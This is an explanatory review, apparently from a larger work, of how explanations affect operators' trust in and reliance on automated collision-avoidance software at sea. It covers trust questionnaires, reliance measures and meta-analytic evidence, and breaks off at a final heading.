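# Explainability and trust in human-machine teams, with evidence from autonomous ship navigation

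## What do trust, explanation and teaming mean for the people who navigate a ship?

An automated system is explainable if it can give reasons for its outputs or actions. Researchers have studied how people work with automation, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently wherever artificial intelligence gives advice. They ask how explanations affect people's trust and whether they improve people's decisions. These questions now matter in ship navigation, where software can detect a risk of collision and propose or carry out a manoeuvre while a navigator supervises from the bridge or an office ashore. The navigator has to judge, often within minutes, whether the manoeuvre is a good one.

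### A watch on a conventional bridge

On a merchant ship at sea, the deck officers take turns in charge of navigation, commonly in four-hour watches. The officer of the watch stands on the bridge, at night usually with a second person as lookout, and keeps the ship on its planned route and clear of other vessels and hazards. The collision regulations (COLREGs) are the international rules on which vessel gives way and how. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means (American Nautical Services, *COLREGS*).

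The instruments on a modern bridge include radar, which shows echoes from ships and coastlines. A plotting function follows each echo and computes the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if both keep their predicted tracks, and the time left until they reach it. The electronic chart, ECDIS, shows the ship's satellite position over the charted depths and the planned route. Through the automatic identification system, AIS, ships broadcast their names, positions, courses and speeds to one another by radio. The officer also looks out of the window because each of these sources has gaps. Radar can lose a small wooden boat among the echoes of the waves, and AIS shows only vessels that transmit, which many fishing boats and yachts do not.

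When ships are in sight of one another, their relative positions and headings determine which gives way. According to the summary in *COLREG Rules*, an overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes, and two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way by taking early and substantial action. The other stands on, which means it keeps its course and speed, but it may act if the first vessel fails to. The regulations don't define "early" in miles or "substantial" in degrees, so the officer judges both from the traffic, the depth of water, the weather and a guess at what the other ship will do next.

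Suppose a container ship is steaming north at 16 knots at night. Six nautical miles away, about 39 degrees to the right of its bow, a tanker is heading west at 12 knots. The radar plot gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 0.2 miles in 18 minutes, far too close for ships of this size. The container ship must give way because the tanker is on its starboard side. A prompt turn of 30 degrees to starboard would take it behind the tanker with more than a mile and a half to spare.

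The officer needs situation awareness here. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts. Level 1 is perceiving the surroundings, such as an echo on the screen or a red light off the bow. Level 2 is understanding them, for example that a tanker is crossing and the container ship has the duty to keep clear. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, for example that the ships will pass 0.2 miles apart in 18 minutes. Crews can lose situation awareness even when automation is not the cause. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, cites the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which failed to give way and collided with the ACX Crystal in 2017 after poor communication between its bridge and its combat information centre.

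### When software proposes the turn

A collision-avoidance system does part of this work using the same radar and AIS data, often with cameras added. In the crossing above, it might display the 30-degree turn as a proposal. The officer then checks a proposed manoeuvre instead of finding one herself. If the software also steers the ship, she has limited time to check, because the turn will happen unless she stops it. Engineers have long called this supervisory control, in which the person sets the goals, monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong.

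The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorts maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) into four degrees, which Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, set out:

| Degree | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board |
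| 2 | Remote control, with seafarers on board |
| 3 | Remote control, with no seafarers on board |
| 4 | Full autonomy |

The scale describes where people are better than it describes their work. Zhang and colleagues point out that even at the fourth degree, people ashore still monitor the ship and serve as a backup. In a remote operations centre, they either steer in real time (remote control) or watch and intervene only when needed (remote supervision). An officer on a first-degree bridge who watches the software make a turn is doing much the same job as a remote supervisor, except that the officer can also look out of the window. Steering by remote control is a rather different job.

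A person remains responsible in all these arrangements. Under the IMO's new and so far non-mandatory code for autonomous ships, the master is responsible for the ship even when not on board, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). But monitoring is difficult because people who only watch tend to lose track of what is happening. Josten describes errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no proper alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows a faulty instruction. Manual skill can also decay over time, leaving an officer who suddenly has to take over out of practice.

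### Trust, and whether it is deserved

Whether the officer lets the turn go ahead depends partly on trust. Much of this field uses the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the crossing, the officer's goal is to clear the tanker. She is uncertain what the tanker and the software will do, and she is vulnerable to a collision for which she would be held responsible.

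Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs shape that attitude, which shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. They objected to earlier definitions of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as a state that follows from relying on someone, because these confuse trust with other things that affect behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. An officer who trusts the system may still steer by hand because engaging it would take longer than the turn. Another may doubt the system but accept its proposed turn because three other ships need her attention.

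Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Compliance is a narrower kind of reliance in which a person follows a specific recommendation, such as the 30-degree turn. Most experiments measure compliance because it is easy to count.

An officer who trusts the system and complies with it may be wrong to do so, depending on the system's trustworthiness, which is how well it actually performs in given conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that its proposals are sound 99% of the time in open water, where nearly every vessel transmits AIS, and 80% of the time on a coastal fishing ground. Calibrated trust matches trustworthiness, so it would be high in open water and guarded on the fishing ground. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so an officer's trust has poor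 resolution if it barely drops when she reaches the fishing ground. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function and the right moment. For example, she might trust the system's tracking of large ships but doubt its detection of small boats, and doubt that detection more when the sea is rising.

Suppose there is also a wooden fishing boat without AIS two miles off, 30 degrees to the right of the bow, where wave echoes hide it from the radar. The proposed turn would point the container ship straight at it, and an officer who accepts the turn is over-relying on the system. If the boat isn't there, an officer who rejects the turn is under-relying on it. Lee and See give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Operators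 in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

Neither a single outcome nor a long run of good ones shows whether an officer's trust is well calibrated. An officer who accepts every proposal in open water will be right 99 times in 100 without judging any of them. She can be told apart from an attentive colleague only when a proposal is bad. Bad proposals are rare at sea, which is one reason researchers stage them in simulators.

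Simulator results from maritime students may not hold for serving officers. Lee and See report a 1996 finding by Victor Riley that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

### Showing and explaining

Transparency means showing what a system perceives, what it is doing and what it will do next. An explanation is an account of why the system reached an output or chose an action. The National Academies, and Endsley in her own work, distinguish the two largely by time. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions and forms part of situation awareness. Explainability is retrospective and concerns the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation.

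In the crossing, a screen that marks every tracked vessel and draws the intended route provides transparency. A message stating that the tanker is to starboard, that the CPA is 0.2 miles and that the crossing rule therefore calls for a turn is an explanation. The difference matters because the calculation left out the fishing boat, so the message can be entirely true and still not mention it. The screen could help an officer who has seen a dim lamp through the window notice that no symbol marks it.

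The committee thought that in time-pressed work people decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations would chiefly help later, by improving the person's mental model, or understanding of how the system works. Where there is time to digest them, explanations can affect the decision itself. Ship navigation falls between these cases. Eighteen minutes is ample time to read two lines of text, but much less so in a strait with five encounters developing at once. A collision-avoidance system may also give its reasons together with a proposal, before anyone has turned the wheel, so "backward-looking" has to refer to the software's choice rather than the ship's manoeuvre.

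Maritime researchers do not always distinguish transparency from explainability. Zhang and colleagues treat "automation transparency" as another name for explainable AI, so readers have to check what a study showed on the screen to tell which of the two it tested.

### Is it a team?

The National Academies define a human-AI team broadly, as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The key requirement is interdependence. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map, but they are not team members because they have no roles of their own to coordinate with the soldier's.

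Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, require more of a machine teammate. It must have agency, meaning the capability and authority to act, and it must communicate in a way that lets the person understand its intent. The person and the machine must also share a mental model of the task and of who does what, and depend on each other. The paper contrasts an autopilot, which a pilot treats as one of the aircraft's controls, with an autonomous drone flying as wingman, which the same pilot would have to rely on in a fight.

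The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate. According to the National Academies' account of his view, designers may be unable to deliver the perfect teammate they promise, and users will be misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make clear that the machine is a tool under human control. The National Academies committee replied that armed forces have long worked with animals as team members, and that the word does not imply equal authority or responsibility. It also conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell substantially short of what a good teammate needs. Experiments can test part of this disagreement, because a label that raises expectations may also raise trust. *What's in a Name?* (2026), an article in *Human Factors*, observes that the use of "teammate" for AI has outpaced the evidence.

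A loose sense of "team" is enough to describe an officer and navigation software working together on a ship. The software can track forty vessels without tiring and the officer can see the lamp on a fishing boat, so a safe passage may depend on both, though only the officer is accountable for it.

### What explanations might do to trust, and trust to explanations

Some maritime work aims to raise trust through explanations. In *From Sea to System*, Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025) designed a survey in which seafarers choose an action from a radar image, then see the decision of a "maritime assistant" and the feature that most influenced it. Questionnaires then ask about satisfaction and trust, with the eventual aim of learning whether seafarers would be willing to adopt such systems. The paper presents the design but no results. Even a large rise in those scores would not show whether the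 seafarers had become better at spotting a bad proposal.

Explanations may also help officers calibrate their trust. Lee and See hold that trust rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly supply information about process, and a successful one can lower trust where the automation is weak. For example, an officer who learns that the software computes its turns from radar and AIS tracks alone can work out that it will do worse on a fishing ground, among small boats that transmit nothing, and can trust it less there.

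Explanations can also persuade through their style. The National Academies note that a system that talks like a pilot may win the trust a pilot would deserve, regardless of what it says. A message in the vocabulary of the COLREGs could raise an officer's trust equally for the sound turn and for the turn towards the fishing boat, so that trust would be no better calibrated.

People's behaviour may change even as it stops correlating with their trust. In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, showing people why a route planner proposed redirecting a drone doubled their compliance, but an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Detecting both effects required measuring both trust and compliance.

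Trust could also affect how officers use explanations. An officer who has watched the system handle two hundred crossings well may accept the next turn without opening the explanation. One who distrusts the system may reject the turn just as quickly, or may read every line looking for the mistake. If so, officers whose trust is high and misplaced are the least likely to see a warning inside an explanation.

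## How do researchers measure an operator's trust?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from something they can record. After a simulated watch, they might give the officer a questionnaire about the collision-avoidance system. They might also log whether she accepted a 30-degree turn the system proposed, how long she took to decide, and where she looked in the meantime. These records often conflict. Researchers also can't tell from them whether she was right to accept the turn unless they know whether it was safe.

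### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, among them "I am wary of the system" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". The other seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". Researchers commonly reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and then average all twelve.

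Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe the word study behind the scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they had to do with trust. Another 120 students rated a revised list of 96, and 30 more judged how similar 30 of the words were, pair by pair. The researchers grouped the words that people found similar and wrote a statement for each group. "The system is reliable", for example, represents a group that included "reliability", "honesty", "friendship" and "love". The students were thinking about automated systems in general rather than a particular one. Jian and colleagues called the result a proposed scale and wanted others to validate it in experiments where a system's quality changed.

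Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), an online catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, point out that the students rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Some of the wording also fits a machine badly. "Underhanded" and "deceptive" imply a motive, so an officer who has just watched the software miss a fishing boat may still answer "not at all" to both, which raises her trust score. Her rating for "I am familiar with the system" can also rise with every watch while her trust falls.

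*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey skews answers towards the positive end and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that a group trusts a system. Comparing two groups that filled in the same survey is safer, since the skew should affect both.

The fullest recent test, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. In each of its two online studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI application such as a self-driving car. Scores were much higher when the description showed the application performing well or behaving with integrity. The twelve items also had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

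However, the items fell into two groups, trust and distrust, whereas Jian and colleagues had concluded that these were opposite ends of one dimension. McGrath and colleagues say the split may come only from mixing positive and negative wording. If the split is real, a single average would not show when an officer is both confident in the software and wary of it, which may be a sensible attitude on a fishing ground.

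McGrath and colleagues also cut the scale to three items, on confidence, reliability and trust, so that researchers could repeat it during a task. In follow-up studies, the short version predicted people's intention to use an AI assistant about as well as the long one. The participants had only read about the assistant, so nobody could check whether they would have used it.

A later scale by Körber, from 2019, covers more aspects of trust in 19 items. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), they include "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". These correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose, which Lee and See regard as the bases of trust. This breadth is a problem in a study of explanations, because a screen that makes the system's state clearer will directly raise the score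 on the second of these items. The average over all the items could then rise even if nobody was more willing to depend on the system. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each group of items separately.

Other questionnaires concern the explanation instead of the system. Robert Hoffman and colleagues set out two in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The first is a checklist that independent researchers use to judge how good an explanation is, outside its context of use. The second is a satisfaction scale that users complete after receiving an explanation, rating how well they feel they understand the system. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which used the satisfaction scale alongside a German version of Jian's questionnaire, gives a sample item: "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works."

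Operators can feel that they understand a system when they don't. An officer may be fully satisfied with the message about the tanker and still not realise that the software can miss a wooden boat. To test her understanding, a researcher would have to ask her to predict where the software will fail.

### What people do with the advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of recommendations a person follows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, calls this the agreement fraction. But people often agree with advice because they had already reached the same conclusion. If an officer was already about to turn 30 degrees to starboard, her acceptance of advice to do so doesn't show whether she relies on the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes every case in which the person's first decision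 matches the advice.

To tell whether people relied on advice or would have given the same answer without it, researchers ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this design. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice, which applies to numerical answers, is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first answer. If a ship's officer first plans a turn of 10 degrees, the system proposes 30 and she settles on 25, she has moved 15 of the 20 degrees, so the weight is 0.75.

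When the software steers unless someone stops it, researchers may have no first decision to record, so they count overrides instead. An override can mean distrust, but it can also mean that the officer has seen a light through the window or wants to practice manual steering. The lack of an override is equally hard to interpret, because an officer who never noticed the turn leaves the same record as one who checked and approved it. Response times are also hard to interpret, because an officer might accept quickly out of confidence in the system or because she has four other ships to deal with.

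Monitoring looks like a more promising measure, since people who trust a system should feel less need to watch it. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust ratings and eye movements towards the automation. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means there is a perfect one. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural sign of trust. But the average rests on three correlations from two experiments, with 35 and 6 participants, and trust accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in looking.

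### Trust from one minute to the next

A questionnaire at the end of a watch gives one score for several hours, during which the officer's trust may have fallen and recovered. Some researchers therefore ask for a quick rating every minute or so, and try to predict the ratings from bodily signals so that they can eventually measure trust without asking.

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They could open a classification, inspect the images it was based on and agree or disagree, while a second task divided their attention. Over four sessions they worked with four versions of the system, which were right either 67% or 84% of the time and explained their confidence in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds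 the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which produced 2,304 ratings in total.

Meanwhile, sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers combined these signals with button clicks and background questionnaires in a regression model, which they fitted to five-sixths of the trials and tested on the rest. On average, the model accounted for 64% of the variation in the unseen ratings (a Q² of 0.64), with a typical error of about 13% of the slider's length.

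That is a good result for trust, but it doesn't show that the model would work on a ship. The test trials came from the same 12 people whose other trials were used to train the model. Some of them rated every version high or every version low, so part of the accuracy may come from recognising a person's usual level. The predictions got worse when the researchers tested the model on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. The model also used an average of 320 predictors, including how often people agreed with the system, so its accuracy doesn't show how well body measurements alone predict trust. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that operators are unlikely to wear six kinds of sensor at work.

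In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) accounted for differences between people by building a separate model for each of 10 students. The students watched a simulated robot arm place blocks with 90% or 30% accuracy and moved a trust slider whenever they wished, so they were not interrupted for ratings. Measures of how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together predicted the ratings better than signal strength did. Such a personal model would need a calibration session for every new operator.

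Both studies used the slider ratings as the "true" value of trust. Sensors can therefore replace some of the ratings, but their estimates will repeat any errors in them. If an officer's trust is badly misplaced, a perfect model would reproduce the misplaced score.

### Separating good reliance from bad

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take account of whether the advice was right. Both need a first decision, the advice and a final decision, and both use only cases where exactly one of the person and the AI was right at the start. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

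- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

A low score on the first indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. In a hypothetical example, an officer works through 100 simulated encounters, choosing a manoeuvre before and after she sees the system's proposal.

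| Her first choice | The proposal | Encounters | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Agrees in all 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Agrees in all 5 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. If she then gives the system 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, the score seems reasonable, because the system was right 85 times in 100 and with its help she went from 75 right choices to 84. But you can't tell from that score, or from her agreement fraction of 91%, that she gave up a safe manoeuvre for an unsafe one in six of the ten encounters where she was right at first and the system was wrong.

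Accuracy can hide the same thing. A colleague who switched in only 12 of the 20 encounters and kept their own choice in 7 of the 10 would also make 84 right choices. The two officers make different mistakes. The measures count every mistake equally, but which officer is better to have on the bridge depends on how dangerous each mistake is.

Experiments have found that relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that gave examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples would have looked like an improvement if only relative AI reliance had been reported.

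A relative self-reliance of 0.40 is not always a fault. If nothing on the screen or outside the window distinguished the 15 bad proposals from the 85 good ones, the officer's best policy would be to accept everything. She would then make 85 right choices, one more than she managed, with scores of 1.00 and 0. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining the information in their own judgement and in the AI's recommendation. By that standard, the officer over-relied only if she had some usable sign that the proposal was bad, such as the fishing boat's lamp.

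Raees and Papangelis report that 10 of their 22 experiments used relative AI reliance, 9 used relative self-reliance, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22. The measures are also harder to apply at sea. If an officer has to commit to a manoeuvre before she sees the proposal, she has to think first, which she might not do on a real watch. Someone also has to decide which manoeuvres count as right, when turns of 25 and 35 degrees may both be safe and the regulations give no figure. Bad proposals are scarce even in a simulator session, and with only ten cases that count, as in the example, one changed decision moves relative self-reliance by 0.10.

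### How closely behaviour follows trust

Trust ratings don't predict behaviour well, so a questionnaire can't replace measuring what operators do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that had measured both trust and "dependence", their term for what people do with automation, including carrying on as usual because no alarm has sounded. On average, the correlation between the two across people was quite low. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise the result as no significant correlation, meaning that people who trusted automation more were not necessarily more likely to depend on it.

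Patton's dissertation contains what appears to be an earlier version of the review, with the individual figures. The correlations between trust and dependence ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The highest correlation came from an experiment with six participants. Given the wide range, trust may matter a good deal in some tasks and hardly at all in others, but Patton found too few studies to say which.

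Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Both trust and dependence increased with reliability, but trust increased more than twice as much. Suppose a better radar makes the collision-avoidance system more reliable, and officers' trust ratings rise by 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). If the same pattern held, their acceptance of the system's proposals would rise by less than 0.4 of a standard deviation. A company that measured only the ratings would overestimate how much its officers' behavior had changed. Because these experiments varied reliability, they don't show whether explanations produce the same gap.

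Individual studies have found stronger links. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. Part of the difference may be because the questions were about relying on the system, which is closer to the behaviour than trust in general. Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 among 72 undergraduates in a simplified ship-collision task, and Patton's average already includes this result. Even a correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained.

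In McGrath and colleagues' studies, by contrast, trust scores and a few background variables together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use an application. Participants reported both their trust and their intentions on the same form, about the same short description, with nothing else competing for their attention. An officer on watch also has her own skill to consider. Patton's review of earlier work suggests that people use automation more when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Two officers with identical trust scores may therefore act differently because one is, or believes she is, the better ship-handler.

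### Situation awareness and workload

Studies of displays often report situation awareness or workload rather than trust. The standard test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, then checks the answers against the simulator's record. For the crossing, the researcher might ask where the tanker is, which ship must give way and how close the two will pass, with one question for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

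SAGAT's advantage over a questionnaire is that its answers can be marked right or wrong. But the questions are about the traffic, and an officer can answer them all correctly whether or not she trusts the software. A poor score is just as ambiguous, because she may have stopped looking at the traffic out of too much trust in the software or because she was too busy. Freezing the simulation also interrupts her work and tests her memory, whereas on a real bridge she could look at the radar again.

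Workload is roughly the mental effort a task demands compared with what the person has available. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers can also add a second task and measure how much performance on it declines. If workload drops after a ship gets a collision-avoidance system, officers may trust the system enough to leave the tracking to it, or the screen may just be easier to read.

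Workload can make a behavioural measure of trust misleading. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under a heavier workload looked at the automated task less and also trusted the automation less. A researcher who recorded only eye movements, and took less looking as a sign of more trust, would have wrongly concluded that these people trusted the automation more.

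## Do explanations raise trust?

People tend to report slightly more trust in systems that give explanations. But results vary widely across studies, and researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim to raise trust.

### The average across 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies, which averages their results and gives the more precise ones more weight. It found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. The 95% confidence interval was 0.174 to 0.218, so chance is unlikely to account for the relationship.

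The correlation of 0.196 is still small. Its square is about 0.04, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. If 100 officers used a system that was more explainable than average and another 100 used one that was less so, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that about 56 of the first group had above-average trust, compared with 44 of the second. With no correlation, it would be 50 in each group.

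Atf and Lewis call this relationship "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. "Weak" is closer to the usual convention in psychology, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. They also give the average as 0.194 at one point, a difference too small to matter.

The spread between studies matters more. Atf and Lewis report an I² of about 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They therefore used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from one setting to another and estimates the average. The confidence interval shows how precisely they know that average, but not what to expect from a particular system. That depends on the variance of the true correlations, which they estimate at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them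 lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. A shipping company that adds explanations to its collision-avoidance system might therefore see almost no relationship between the explanations and its officers' trust, or quite a noticeable one.

### Does the explanation cause the trust?

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used interviews or observation. Some trust questionnaires, such as Körber's, include items about clarity, so part of the correlation between explainability and trust may come from asking about nearly the same thing twice.

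Trust may also affect how people judge explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust AI if they found its results explainable. Good explanations may have raised their trust, but physicians who already trusted the AI may also have judged its explanations more favorably.

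Experiments can separate these possibilities because the researcher decides who sees an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online and showed them the kind of charts data scientists use to explain a model's predictions. The seven scenarios ranged from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Each person rated every scenario twice, in random order, once with the chart alone and once with an added text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's stated trust in the prediction by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 3.76. It also raised their sense that they understood the model, which accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26 points in the statistical analysis.

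However, the texts contained more than the model's reasons, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end with how the chart helps real users and to mention any known gains in accuracy. The circuit-board text reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Lee and See would class this as information about performance, which could raise trust by itself. Also, the participants only gave ratings, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have trusted a bad prediction just as much.

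### Where trust rose, and where it didn't

Three reviews counted studies instead of averaging their results. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies that had tested explanations on practising clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covered 51 studies of medical images, 33 of which explicitly measured trust or confidence. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, 2025) reviewed 25 papers on self-driving cars, 14 of which measured trust directly, to draw lessons for autonomous vessels.

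| Review | Studies of trust | Rose | Mixed or conditional | No clear effect | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranjan and colleagues | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The medical imaging studies look the most favourable, but about two-thirds of the 51 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% to be at high risk of bias. The ten studies in the earlier review all had at least a moderate risk of bias, and their clearly reported sample sizes ranged from 2 to 295.

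The seven driving studies with no clear effect are also weak evidence that explanations do nothing. Their median sample was 60 people. A simple survey of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, although the chance is higher if each participant tries the car both with and without explanations. One of the seven studies had eight participants and no significance test. Another relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures a questionnaire's internal consistency and can't show whether explanations had an effect. Only one study, with 40 participants, reported positive evidence of no effect, which its data favoured by about three to one.

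Understanding improved more consistently than trust. All six driving studies that measured understanding found an increase, although five used questions the researchers wrote themselves. People can apparently understand a car better without trusting it more. Understanding and trust rose together in Truss and colleagues' experiment, but its texts consistently presented the charts as helpful.

Ranjan and colleagues turned to research on cars because researchers had hardly begun to test whether explanations build trust in autonomous ships. They think cars and ships are similar enough for findings about one to apply to the other, but note that ships' officers work in teams and have specialist training, while almost anyone may ride in a car. In 12 of the 25 papers, the car was fully autonomous, which made the participant more like a passenger than an officer of the watch.

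### Why results differ

Timing is one reason. Five of the driving studies compared explanations given at different moments, and none found that people trusted the car most when the explanation came after the event. Explaining just before or during the manoeuvre worked best in two studies. Explaining beforehand and letting the person accept or refuse worked best in two others, and the two approaches worked equally well in the fifth. An officer who learns about the tanker before the ship turns can check the radar and expect the turn. If she learns about it afterwards, the turn has already surprised her, and the message may sound like an excuse.

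When people can refuse a manoeuvre, though, their trust may come from the veto rather than the explanation. In the study with eight participants, being able to decide also increased mental workload. The extra work may be easier to manage at sea, because the officer in the crossing has several minutes to respond, whereas drivers typically had five to ten seconds.

Too much detail can make explanations harder to use. In one of the medical imaging studies, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of AI advice about breast cancer. The extra detail didn't change their trust but made the explanations harder to understand. Some of the clinicians in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review skipped long or repetitive explanations. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, found that giving several types of explanation at once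 increased people's mental load.

Explanations may be most useful when they convey what the situation means. A driving study with 340 participants compared explanations based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and those at level 2, understanding, produced the most trust. In the crossing, a level 2 explanation would be a message that the tanker is crossing from starboard and the container ship must give way.

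People's own knowledge can change or even reverse the effect. Truss and colleagues found the largest gains among participants with the least experience of such charts. Experts are better able to notice when an explanation is wrong. In the one imaging study where trust fell, radiologists saw heat maps meant to show which parts of a prostate scan had led the AI to its conclusion, but the maps located the suspicious areas poorly. A layperson might have found the same maps impressive. A cadet might accept a message that cites the crossing rule, while an experienced officer notices that the other vessel is fishing, so a different rule applies.

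People also need enough information to judge an explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that gave the range of values over which the AI's answer would change. People given these explanations relied on the AI more than people given no explanation, but only when they could see all the facts the AI had used. When the researchers hid important facts, people relied on the AI most of the time whether or not they had an explanation. This experiment measured behaviour, so the result may not hold for stated trust.

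Whether explanations raise trust may depend most on the quality of the system. If explanations worked perfectly, they would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. Across studies with equal numbers of good and bad systems, these effects could cancel out and leave an average close to zero. The average would also be close to zero if people ignored the explanations. Atf and Lewis's small correlation therefore doesn't show whether explanations help people trust the right systems.

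### Should explanations aim to raise trust?

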